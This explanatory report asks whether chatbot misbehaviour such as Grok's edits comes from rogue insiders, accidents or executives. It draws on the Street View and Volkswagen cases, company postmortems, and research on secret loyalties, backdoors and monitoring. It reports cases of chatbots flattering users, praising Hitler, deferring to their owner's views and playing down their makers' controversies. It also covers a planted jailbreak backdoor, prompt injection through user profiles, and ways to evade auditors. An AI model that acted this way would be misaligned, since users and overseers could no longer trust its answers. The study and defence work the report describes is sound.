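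These findings are hard to reconcile with Schmidt's description of a "clear violation". Team members told the FCC that engineers could change the project's code without a manager's approval. If so, the engineer may not have broken any rule about code. A manager had also technically approved the plan, but did so before the document was written, so it is debatable whether the change was sanctioned.

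But the FCC did not reject Google's story entirely. It traced the collection to "a deliberate software design decision by one of the Google employees", according to Dark Reading's *Google Street View Pursued Wardriving By Design*. The engineer invoked his right not to incriminate himself, so the FCC never heard his version. The agency found no legal precedent for treating the collection as a crime, but fined Google $25,000 for obstructing the inquiry. Among other things, it accused the company of withholding an email in which the engineer and a senior manager openly discussed his examination of the data.

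Readers of the report disagreed about what it proved. EPIC concluded that Google had intercepted the data intentionally, for business purposes. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, reopened its case because of the report and reached a milder verdict. ICO's *Further action for Google over Wi-Fi data collection* (2013) describes "a serious lack of management oversight" but finds insufficient evidence that Google as a company meant to collect personal data. The law scholar James Grimmelmann was scathing about the managers but fairly kind to the engineer, who had at least thought about the legal risks. In Laboratorium's *Google's Wardriving* (2012), he repeated an earlier judgment that "Google's management is literally not in control of the company."

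The ICO's reading seems the safest. It strongly supports the sceptics' second complaint but only partly supports the first. One engineer did write the code, as Google had said, but he did not hide it.

### Volkswagen: "a couple of software engineers"

Volkswagen's explanation fared much worse. In September 2015 the carmaker admitted fitting millions of diesel cars with software to cheat on emissions tests. The software cut pollution when it detected a test and allowed far more on the road. On 8 October Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's US business, told a committee of Congress that "this was not a corporate decision" and that, to his best knowledge, it was "a couple of software engineers who put this in for whatever reason", according to CNN Money's *VW chief* (2015).

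Joe Barton, a Republican from Texas, reminded Horn that he was under oath and asked whether the top of such a well-run company could really have missed the cheating. Horn answered, "I agree, it's very hard to believe" (Boise State Public Radio, 2015). He said he had learned of it only the month before and felt deceived himself. He may well have been repeating in good faith what he had heard from Germany.

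Fifteen months later Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion and plead guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It later entered the plea in Detroit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* calls the affair a "decade-long scheme". Prosecutors alleged that at least 40 employees had helped destroy evidence, according to Biesecker, Krisher and Durbin in *VW pleads guilty in emissions scandal; 6 employees indicted*.

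The six Volkswagen employees indicted in January 2017 included senior managers. JURIST's *DOJ indicts six Volkswagen employees over conspiracy to cheat emissions tests* (2017) lists a former head of development, Heinz-Jakob Neusser, and a former head of engine development, Jens Hadler. A German court later convicted both men and two other managers. On 26 May 2025, it sentenced Hadler to four and a half years in prison and Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer, to two years and seven months, as Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports. Neusser received a suspended sentence, according to Fortune (2025). All four could appeal.

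Horn also made a narrower claim, quoted by DW, that no board meeting had authorized the software. The guilty plea and the convictions are consistent with that claim, but they rule out the idea that a couple of engineers acted alone.

### What two bad cases can prove

The two cases show that a company can blame a few engineers, sound sincere and be wrong, and that outsiders may need years and legal powers to find out. Google's design document came out only through the FCC's inquiry, and almost ten years passed between Horn's testimony and the German verdicts.

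The sceptics' examples cannot show how often the explanation is true. Suppose 100 companies blame a single employee and 95 of them are right. In most of those 95 cases, the company disciplines someone, repairs the fault and attracts no further attention. Regulators and prosecutors concentrate on cases that look suspicious or did great harm, so false explanations are far more likely to be discovered and remembered. The case of the engineer whom Google dismissed in September 2010 is probably one where the explanation was true. Gawker reported that he had looked into the accounts of four teenagers. There is no obvious reason to doubt that he acted alone, but nobody cites the case as an example of a company telling the truth.

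Grok's edits also needed fewer people than either scandal. Volkswagen's software had to work in millions of cars for years, and everyone who installed Google's had to handle it, so it would have been surprising if only one or two people had known. One person can edit a prompt in a few minutes, and the May edit lasted only hours. This favours xAI, because it makes a lone culprit much more believable. But the same ease would have suited an executive who wanted a quick change, so it does not help to show which of them was responsible.

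### xAI's reply

xAI's answer to the suspicion about Musk came in February, when Babuschkin denied that he had been involved at any point. Babuschkin also called the edit "obviously not in line with our values", as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025) records. In May the company replied to the wider distrust by citing its "thorough investigation" and publishing its prompts, which it hoped would strengthen people's trust in Grok. It did not release the investigation's findings.

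The February denial is clear and came from someone with access to the records, but he was also defending his own company. Nobody outside xAI has been able to check it. No public evidence shows who made either edit or whether anyone with authority approved it.

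## The engineers' view: most unwanted changes are accidents

xAI and its sceptics disagreed about who had changed Grok in February and May 2025, but both took it that somebody had meant to. Engineers who run large online services usually start from a different assumption. Their companies alter a product constantly, nearly always with approval, and some of the alterations go wrong. When a chatbot turns strange, these engineers look for a recent update before they look for a culprit.

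### Looking for the fault in the system

Their usual tool is the blameless postmortem, a written account of an incident, its cause and the repairs. The investigators assume that everyone involved was trying to do a good job, and they ask why each action seemed sensible at the time. They build a timeline from logs and interviews, list the conditions that allowed the fault, and give every repair an owner and a deadline. The account describes what people did, often in detail, but recommends no punishment. The idea came to software from aviation and medicine. John Allspaw, then an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, did much to spread it with a 2012 essay.

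Suppose an engineer mistakes the live prompt for the test copy. A manager who wants someone to blame can stop at the engineer. In a blameless inquiry, investigators also ask why the two copies looked alike on screen and why one person could publish the text alone. Dismissing the engineer would fix neither problem, and someone else could make the same mistake.

Defenders of the method say it also gets closer to the truth. The person who made a change usually knows things that no log contains, like what they were trying to do and which warning they ignored, and people who expect punishment keep such things to themselves. There is some evidence for this from a 1996 study of hospital nursing units, in which the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found that better-led units recorded more drug errors, apparently because their nurses felt safer reporting them. Similarly, a company that admits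 its faults may look more accident-prone to outsiders than one that hides them.

Three incidents from 2025 show how the approach works on chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their incidents. xAI's account was shorter, and Engadget quotes much of it.

| | ChatGPT, April | Claude, August–September | Grok on X, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, according to the company | Several training changes that together weakened the signal against flattery | A routing error, a server misconfiguration and a compiler fault | A code update that brought back retired instructions |
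| Duration | About five days | About six weeks for the longest fault | 16 hours |
| How the company found it | User feedback and its own monitoring over the launch weekend | Persistent complaints from users | Staff saw the replies on the morning of 8 July |
| Main repairs | Restored the old model and added tests for flattery | Fixed the faults and began testing live systems continuously | Removed the old code and restructured the system |

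### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. It combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Staff had tested many of these changes separately and liked the results, but by Sunday they could see that the combination had gone wrong.

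No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that encouraged a well-meaning user's harmful ideas could pass them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, which is decent evidence that nobody wanted it. But OpenAI should have expected some flattery, since it concedes that the thumbs-up ratings it had added to the training can favour agreeable responses.

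OpenAI explained the episode twice in one week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised better training, more tests and more ways for users to adjust the chatbot's personality. This first explanation did not mention that expert testers had been uneasy before launch. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary, calls it "paper thin". Simon Willison also found it thin, but he was delighted with the longer account of 2 May, which he compared to "a good outage postmortem" (Willison, 2025).

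In the longer account, OpenAI admitted the testers' unease. This account is more believable largely because it is more embarrassing, since staff afraid for their jobs might well have left the unease out. OpenAI promised to let such doubts block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected few people to notice. But the company wrote throughout that "we" decided to launch, and did not say who overruled the testers.

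### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's troubles lasted longer because the symptoms were uneven. Users began reporting problems with Claude in early August 2025, but the company could not tell these reports from the usual complaints until late in the month. Some people got good answers throughout. Around 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Complaints jumped when Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the two.

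The company's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they struggled to examine the bad answers users reported.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately serving them a worse model when demand was high. The company replied that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". Its figures partly support this. Misrouting reached 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, but peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Developers who had kept results from more than one service could check whether quality had fallen where Anthropic said it had.

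Even so, finding three bugs cannot prove that a company never lowers quality on purpose. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic cut Claude's default reasoning to reduce delays. That decision does not contradict the earlier denial, but it shows that users who suspect a deliberate choice are sometimes right.

The compiler fault is the best example of why it helps to look beyond the last person who changed the code. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their software occasionally discarded the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. They had fixed one problem, but removing the workaround exposed another, a shortcut for finding the most likely words that sometimes returned completely wrong results.

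Anthropic went on to investigate the shortcut instead of stopping once it could blame whoever had removed the workaround. The shortcut was so erratic that the same question might work once and fail the next time. The company replaced it with an exact method that was slightly less efficient, and added a test for the stray characters that the misconfiguration had produced.

*Model output quality* (2025), a log on Anthropic's public status page, records that the company promised a technical postmortem on 12 September and linked to it five days later. Willison praised the postmortem's detail but noted that Anthropic had had "a very bad month" for reliability.

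Anthropic's 2026 account of its Claude Code faults followed the same pattern, but other companies have explained much less. From 19 August 2026, some users of Grok Lite received strings of unrelated words, including one who had asked for a PDF. According to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026), the company called it "a rare temporary generation glitch" and pointed out that its status page showed no incidents. The statement did not give a cause or describe a repair, and some users said the gibberish continued after they refreshed the page. A technical fault is by far the most likely explanation, since an insider would gain little from making the chatbot produce nonsense.

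### Grok in July 2025

The July episode is harder to classify, because an apparent accident followed a deliberate political edit. On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the holiday weekend the company added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them well. On Tuesday 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the bot was recommending Hitler to deal with Jewish people. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and stopped the bot's public replies.

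xAI put those lines in its public prompt and did not disown them, so they look like a sanctioned change. They also seem to have done their job. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for saying that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. After the edit, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents, according to New York Times tests described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the bot's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, had reported users' complaints about the shift on the Tuesday morning. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, put it down to the new prompt.

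The company's apology, posted late on Friday 11 July, instead blamed the Hitler posts on an update to code "upstream" of the bot. xAI said the update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, had brought back instructions the company had retired. Staff then ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see whether the behaviour stopped, and identified three instructions as the cause. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, xAI said these lines made the bot set aside its "core values" to be engaging and follow the lead of unsavoury posts.

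The apology appeared on Grok's account, where the bot also posts, so there was some doubt about who wrote it. Willison credited it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) judged it to be an official company statement, and other news outlets treated it as one.

The timing supports xAI's account. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. on Monday ends at about 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and NPR reports that the bot appeared to stop posting text that afternoon. The published line had been live since Sunday, according to NPR, or Monday, according to Hansen, but the Hitler posts that reporters dated came on Tuesday. The published line alone therefore probably doesn't explain the worst replies.

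The published line about political incorrectness may still have contributed. If Grok praised Hitler only when its prompt contained both that line and the older one about offending people, removing either would have stopped the posts. An engineer who removed the older line could then reasonably have named it as the cause. xAI named the lines it held responsible without publishing its test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it tested the published line in the same way. The Decoder found a similar permission in the prompt for Grok 4, the model xAI launched on 9 July. xAI's tests may have cleared the line, or management may simply have wanted to keep it.

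Musk's remark on 9 July that the bot was "too compliant" implied that it had merely copied its users, but how much it had done so was also disputed. The bot had already posted a similar excuse. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* (2025), it first denied having written "Heil Hitler" and then said that a troll had manipulated it.

Copying users cannot account for everything Grok posted, although users did goad it. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. The best-known exchange began with a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the account had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". The remark was vile, but it was not about Jews. Grok introduced the antisemitism by picking out the surname and adding "every damn time",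 a phrase from an antisemitic meme.

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that chatbots first learn from unfiltered online data and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. On that view, Grok had already learned the hateful content in training, and the instructions led it to produce that content. Unlike Musk's shorter version, xAI's explanation allows for this, because a bot told to be engaging and unafraid of offence might produce such material unasked.

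### Whether a revived instruction is an accident

Somebody at xAI presumably meant the line about not being afraid to offend when they wrote it, but its return could still have been an accident. Similarly, if a hospital's computer starts printing a withdrawn dosage chart, the printing is an accident even though a doctor wrote the chart on purpose. If xAI's account is true, nobody intended Grok's old lines to come back, so the change in behaviour was accidental.

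However, people at xAI chose the words of the instruction to offend the politically correct at some point. The kind of server misconfiguration that can put Thai characters into an English answer could not have produced them. The wording also resembles the line that the company openly added that weekend. The July incident looks like the accidental return of deliberate text, in a product that management was already pushing in the same direction.

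How careless this was depends on why xAI had retired the lines. If staff had withdrawn them after offensive replies, the company knew they were dangerous and left them where an update could restore them. But if the lines had run for months without trouble, something else must have changed by July, and xAI's list of causes is incomplete. The company did not say when it wrote or retired them.

xAI was also slow to act. It said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff saw the problem.

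### Text planted by users

In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk of watching child sexual abuse material and called for his assassination. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), users had put inflammatory text in their profiles and then got Grok to repeat it. Anyone who saw only the posts might have suspected a disgruntled engineer instead.

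"Prompt injection" normally means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, so that it obeys whoever wrote the text instead of its user or operator. Here Grok may have done little more than what its users asked. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) shows that the label came from Grok itself. Grok had also used it in July 2025 for an episode that xAI later explained differently. The better evidence in 2026 is that the profiles contained the words.

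An edit to the prompt should affect many unrelated people, as the South Africa replies did in May 2025, while planted text should affect only conversations where the bot reads it. The two can also mix. In July 2025, by xAI's account, a fault inside the company made Grok more susceptible to what strangers wrote.

Blaming outsiders can be as convenient as blaming an employee. In November 2025 Grok praised Musk absurdly, rating him the best at a series of obscene feats. PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* quotes Musk's explanation that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated the bot. Leading questions can produce such answers, but they work much better on a model that already tends to praise him.

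### When somebody meant it

The engineers are probably right that most unwanted changes are accidents. If a company makes 2,000 changes to its chatbot in a year and one in 200 causes visible trouble, that is ten accidents, and rogue edits would have to happen almost monthly to match them. Published postmortems are poor evidence for the claim, though, because companies have more reason to disclose an honest mistake than sabotage or an order from management. The general rule is also of little use in judging a case like the May 2025 edit, because faulty code rarely produces sentences about current affairs.

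Critics of the blameless method worry that it protects people who act on purpose. If a saboteur claimed to have mistaken the live prompt for the test copy, investigators would interview them sympathetically and improve the editing screen. Management may also like the method because an account written as "we" throughout shields executives. And an early conclusion that something was a mistake can be wrong, as Google's was about its Street View cars.

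Aviation has had to distinguish mistakes from deliberate acts for decades. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American pilots and other aviation staff. People who promptly report their own errors can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but the protection does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to find causes, not to assign blame. It must hand the lead to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, decides that a crime may have caused the crash.

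An AI company could adopt a similar rule. Its engineers would start every inquiry without assigning blame, and hand it to security staff or lawyers if they found that someone had bypassed review, altered a log or added a line with no engineering purpose. Going by xAI's own accounts, the rule would have required a handover in May 2025, when the company said somebody had "circumvented" its review process, but not in July, when it described only an update that went wrong.

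The company would have to tell its staff the rule in advance. Otherwise an engineer who spoke freely in the first stage might have those words used as evidence in the second, and colleagues would say less next time. The company would also have to decide who can order the switch to the second stage. Officials outside the airline make that decision after an air crash, but in an AI company management would normally make it, which is a poor arrangement when an executive is under suspicion.

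## The security researchers' view: serious tampering would be hidden, and leaders are insiders too

A blameless inquiry starts only once somebody has noticed a problem. Users noticed the Grok changes of February and May 2025 quickly, because they could access the instruction or because the answers were absurd. Researchers who study deliberate tampering with AI models consider such incidents a poor guide to the danger. An insider who wanted a change to last would choose one that users were unlikely to notice, and it would be missing from any list of known cases.

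Suppose insiders tampered with chatbots ten times in a year, six times clumsily and four times carefully, and users caught only the six clumsy attempts. People reading the news would conclude that tampering is always clumsy, and they would see the same news if nobody had made a careful attempt. The argument is a good reason to distrust the public record, but nobody can use it to estimate how much hidden tampering there is.

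### From a worse model to a loyal one

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Subversion ranges from open bias to hidden loyalty. The table applies their scale to the invented company whose chatbot answers questions about fluoride.

| Kind of tampering | Example | Banerjee and Aarne's judgement |
|---|---|---|
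| Degraded performance | The chatbot gets safe doses wrong more often | Test scores would reveal it, and attackers have little reason to bother yet |
| Visible bias | It argues against fluoride, whoever asks | Repeated questions would reveal it, so this is the least worrying kind of subversion |
| Narrow hidden behaviour | It gives bad advice only when a message contains a certain phrase | Already feasible, and can lie dormant during tests |
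| Broad secret loyalty | It looks for chances to help one maker of water equipment, whatever the subject | Beyond the models of early 2026, but the most severe long-term threat |

Visible bias is easier to find than to remove, because engineers can seldom trace it to particular training examples and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Narrow hidden behaviours, which security specialists call backdoors, have already appeared outside the laboratory. In 2025 Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who did not work for the Chinese company DeepSeek, planted one in its R1 model that let users get round the safety guardrails.

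An AI with a secret loyalty favours a particular person or group, whom researchers call the principal. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term for loyalties that someone has created on purpose and not disclosed. The research organisation Forethought summarises their paper in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which explains that a model might act only on a fixed cue or constantly assess whether to act, and might perform one set action or choose for itself how best to help the principal. Researchers have so far demonstrated only the simpler kinds. Lamerton and Roger built some in small models for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), and auditors who could only question the models rarely detected them.

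Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, sets three conditions for a loyalty that could do catastrophic harm:

- The model must serve the principal in the way the principal intended. Banerjee thinks developers can already achieve this, or nearly can.
- It must hide the loyalty from its developers. Banerjee is least sure of this one, because developers can monitor a model's written reasoning and deny it private channels, which nobody can do to a human spy.
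- It must be capable enough, and have enough access, to accomplish something. Banerjee expects models to reach this point once they can do AI research on their own, since a loyal model could then help make its successors loyal too.

Banerjee expects the risk to become serious "probably within a few years". Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of early 2026 lacked the necessary awareness and independence, but newer models are considerably more capable.

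### States, engineers and executives

Banerjee and Aarne rate the possible attackers in words rather than percentages. They consider foreign states the most likely, because states have money, skilled hackers and a record of attacking industrial control systems and nuclear programmes. The main restraint on states is the risk of diplomatic trouble or retaliation if caught.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as a moderately likely source of tampering. An insider might be a foreign recruit, an ideologue or someone with a grievance, and would already know where monitoring is weak. The threat of prosecution should deter some of them. US espionage law clearly covers an employee who works for a foreign government, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case testing whether computer-fraud law covers an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model.

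Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed because they have less money and skill. They leave criminal gangs off the main list because ransomware and theft pay better. They do include AI systems that have developed their own goals and might tamper with their successors, although they doubted that the models of the time could do this.

These are informed guesses, since nobody has a count of attempts. The categories also overlap, because a state can recruit an employee.

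Banerjee and Aarne single out executives among insiders. A senior leader may be able to override security controls and influence the company's own reviews. They expect the temptation to grow if a company makes a sudden leap in capability, because its chief executive could use the new system to sway policy or public debate. They cite Volkswagen, the energy company Enron and the blood-testing company Theranos as warnings about power without accountability. Those cases show that senior people sometimes deceive the public on a large scale, but none involved tampering with an AI model. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about junior researchers, partly because their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

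Others rank leaders higher. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* says that leaders of AI projects "present the greatest risk" of creating secret loyalties. By May 2026 Banerjee was "most concerned about AI company leadership and state actors", partly because executives will be among the last people AI replaces at their companies. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a less likely attacker can still be more worrying if their attempt would do more damage.

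### When the boss approves

Suppose the chief executive of the fluoride company owns shares in a firm that makes water-treatment equipment. The executive tells two engineers to train the chatbot to favour that firm whenever town officials ask for advice, and to keep the change secret. The executive has authority over the product, so the company's log shows a valid approval and the change counts as sanctioned by the usual test. But it is hardly legitimate, because the executive has used the company's product for private gain and hidden this from the users, and probably from the board. The engineer who corrected a dangerous dose one Saturday, by contrast, had a good purpose but no approval.

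Banerjee and Aarne want AI systems free of "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a secret change violates a system's integrity even if the chief executive approved it. Kwon and colleagues also treat secrecy as decisive. If a company states openly that its chatbot will promote the owner's politics, customers can leave, journalists can criticise it and regulators can respond, but none of them can respond to a loyalty they don't know about. However, news networks and social media companies already require their staff to follow a company line, and Banerjee and Aarne think that "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" are hard to tell apart even in human organisations.

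An executive may also control the inquiry. If the chief executive in the example chooses the investigators and they ask only whether someone with authority approved the change, they can truthfully report finding nothing unauthorized. The executive could instead deny having given the order and blame the two engineers, who would have to contradict their boss to clear themselves. Outsiders would learn little from either finding. xAI may have investigated the May 2025 edit honestly, but it did not say in its statement who ran the inquiry or who the investigators reported to.

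### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

A model can also favour its owner without being told to, as may have happened with Grok 4 in July 2025. Two days after the launch, Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok answered "Israel" after displaying reasoning that included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, on the grounds that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

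Other users saw Grok search for Musk's views on abortion and US immigration too. The Decoder found that it didn't do this when asked about the best type of mango. Its behavior also varied on political questions. For one user, Grok looked for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than "you", Grok ran several searches and produced a long table of arguments on both sides.

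Willison obtained the system prompt, which did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. His best guess was that Grok had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it often checked Musk's views when someone asked for its own. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended".

xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. When asked what it thought, the company said, Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". As Willison recorded, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

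Experiments on other models make this explanation plausible. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked chatbots to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of two AI products. In OpenAI's public app, GPT-4o sorted about 98% of the words in favour of GPT over Google's Gemini. Through the programming interface, where it was not told which model it was, the figure fell to 53%, roughly chance. Adding a line telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT brought the figure back to 94%, while a line telling it that it was Gemini reduced the figure to less than 1%. Across the wider set of experiments, models also favoured their own companies and chief executives.

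Grok 4's prompt began by identifying it as "Grok 4 built by xAI". Matching words is very different from looking up the owner's posts, but these results show that a model can favour whatever it identifies as, without special training to prefer one company. They do not rule out such training at xAI. The company had not released a system card, the document in which AI developers usually describe how they trained and tested a model, so outsiders could not check whether training had rewarded deference to Musk.

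The searches were done openly, which is some evidence against a plot. Someone trying to create a secret loyalty would be unlikely to leave Musk's name in reasoning that users could read. Kwon and colleagues mention the episode as an example of a deployed model systematically consulting one person's views, but without evidence of intent, it does not meet their definition of a secret loyalty.

Milder favouritism can be much harder to see. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories, using 25 prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to play down their own makers' controversies compared with those of other companies. The study found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. xAI's models scored 0.15 for bias, on a scale where 1 would mean treating xAI entirely favourably and everyone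 else entirely unfavourably.

One of the answers came from Grok 4.3, after it had read a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's views. When asked whether the user should act differently towards xAI, it replied "No changes needed" and called the behaviour "a transient reasoning quirk". Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable to xAI. An ordinary user might think it a reasonable opinion, and the pattern appeared only when many answers were compared. Broad bias is therefore not always as easy to find as Banerjee and Aarne suggest.

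Finke and Casper leave open whether the companies intended the bias, caused it by accident, or did nothing to cause it and it developed in the models unprompted. If models from four out of seven companies favour their makers, finding the same tendency in another model is weak evidence that somebody planted it. An insider who did plant it could also point to the other models as an excuse.

### Guarding against the people in charge

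Banerjee and Aarne propose several layers of defence because they don't trust any single layer to be enough. Companies would record the sources of their training data and screen it for planted material. They would keep tamper-proof logs of changes to data and models, and require more than one person to authorise a release. After release, they would keep monitoring each model as if it might be compromised, even if it had done well in tests.

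These safeguards are at an early stage. Training datasets are so large that even a very accurate filter will miss some planted material. A company can divide the filtering work between teams so that few insiders understand the whole system, but this slows everyone down and gives those few more power.

A rule that two people must approve a change is a serious obstacle for a junior engineer but a weak one for a chief executive who can dismiss both approvers. To restrain the people at the top, at least one approver or investigator must be someone they can't remove, such as an outside auditor or a person who answers to independent directors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such audits as third-party checks of a company's safety and security claims, using "deep, secure access to non-public information".

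### Whether the threat deserves the effort

Nobody has publicly shown that a commercial AI product contained a deliberate secret loyalty, so it is fair to call the threat speculative. It is also hard to argue about, because people who expect the worst tampering to be invisible will not change their minds when nobody finds any. Banerjee's earlier *Secretly loyal AIs* (2025) conceded that an attacker would have gained nothing valuable by making Claude 4 Opus secretly loyal, because the model was not capable enough to do much for its principal.

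Testing the defences could help settle the argument. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which specialists tamper with isolated test systems and the company's defenders try to detect it. They cite a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, and found the defences inadequate. If AI companies kept catching the planted tampering, there would be less reason to worry about real tampering, but if they repeatedly missed it, the worry would be harder to dismiss as speculation.

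Sceptics can also point out that such a project would need many people, any of whom might talk, and for now that is a real protection. Banerjee thinks one researcher probably could not create a secret loyalty without a lot of help from AI. Forethought replies that a chief executive who had replaced staff with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation loyal "without any humans knowing". This depends on companies automating far more of their research, which many of them are openly trying to do. Even if many human staff were involved, few of them might understand the plan, which is what Google's Street View team told investigators had happened on their project.

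Others would rather spend the effort on misalignment, in which AI systems acquire goals their developers never intended. Banerjee answers that secret loyalties are easier to defend against because there is a human attacker to find. The attacker has to instruct an AI assistant in ordinary language, and the company can monitor those messages. The list of likely principals is short, perhaps 25 high-priority people, or between 500 and 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training. An attacker is also unlikely to get into every company at once, so models from different developers can check one another, whereas misalignment might affect them all. Defenders might also be able to repeat the attacker's method on a test model and learn what traces it leaves, though Banerjee calls this a weak claim.

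Banerjee adds that a company that catches the culprit can stop them from trying again. This works well against a researcher, whom the company can dismiss, but less well against an owner whom nobody can remove. An executive might also control the logs of those messages to the AI assistant. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one developer will pull far ahead of the rest, which would make checking one company's model against another's less useful.

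Secret loyalties are easier to solve than misalignment that arises in ordinary training. That is a good reason to do some of the work now, but it does not make them the greater danger. Researchers do not always have to choose between the two problems, since inspecting a model's weights and monitoring its behaviour could help with both. Logs and approval rules do less against misalignment from ordinary training, but a company would still need them to find out who had edited a prompt.

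## What a model's outputs can and cannot show

Most people who suspect that somebody has altered a chatbot can only ask it questions and read the answers, which researchers call a black-box test. Such tests are a good way to notice a change, and the cheapest methods now cost a few dollars a year. They are much less dependable for finding out what changed, and on their own they almost never reveal who intended it.

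### Same model or different model

A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice because the software picks each word partly at random, so a different answer doesn't prove that anyone changed the model.

Testers deal with this by collecting two batches of answers at different times and estimating how often a difference that large would appear if the same model had written both. Suppose a chatbot asked to name a fruit says "apple" 60 times out of 100 in June and 45 times out of 100 in July. A tester can shuffle the 200 answers, split them into two random piles of 100, and repeat this thousands of times. The number of "apple" answers in the two piles differs by 15 or more in about one shuffle in 20. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that different models wrote the two batches.

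A tester can raise a false alarm over an unchanged model or miss a real change. A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed changes more likely. Anyone who tests continuously needs a very strict threshold, because checking every hour with a one-in-20 risk of a false alarm each time produces more than one false alarm a day on average.

Until recently, cost was a serious obstacle too. A project called DailyBench ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a far cheaper method. The researchers sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the next word. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compared averages, using the same kind of shuffling as in the fruit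 example. They could often detect one step of extra training on a single example.

The drawback is that many services don't provide the probabilities. The researchers tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, which resells access to hundreds of models. An endpoint is the address to which a developer's software sends questions for one model at one provider. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned any probabilities.

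### Why near-ties are so sensitive

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a method called B3IT, which needs only the words a model returns. It uses questions for which two possible first words of the answer are almost equally likely.

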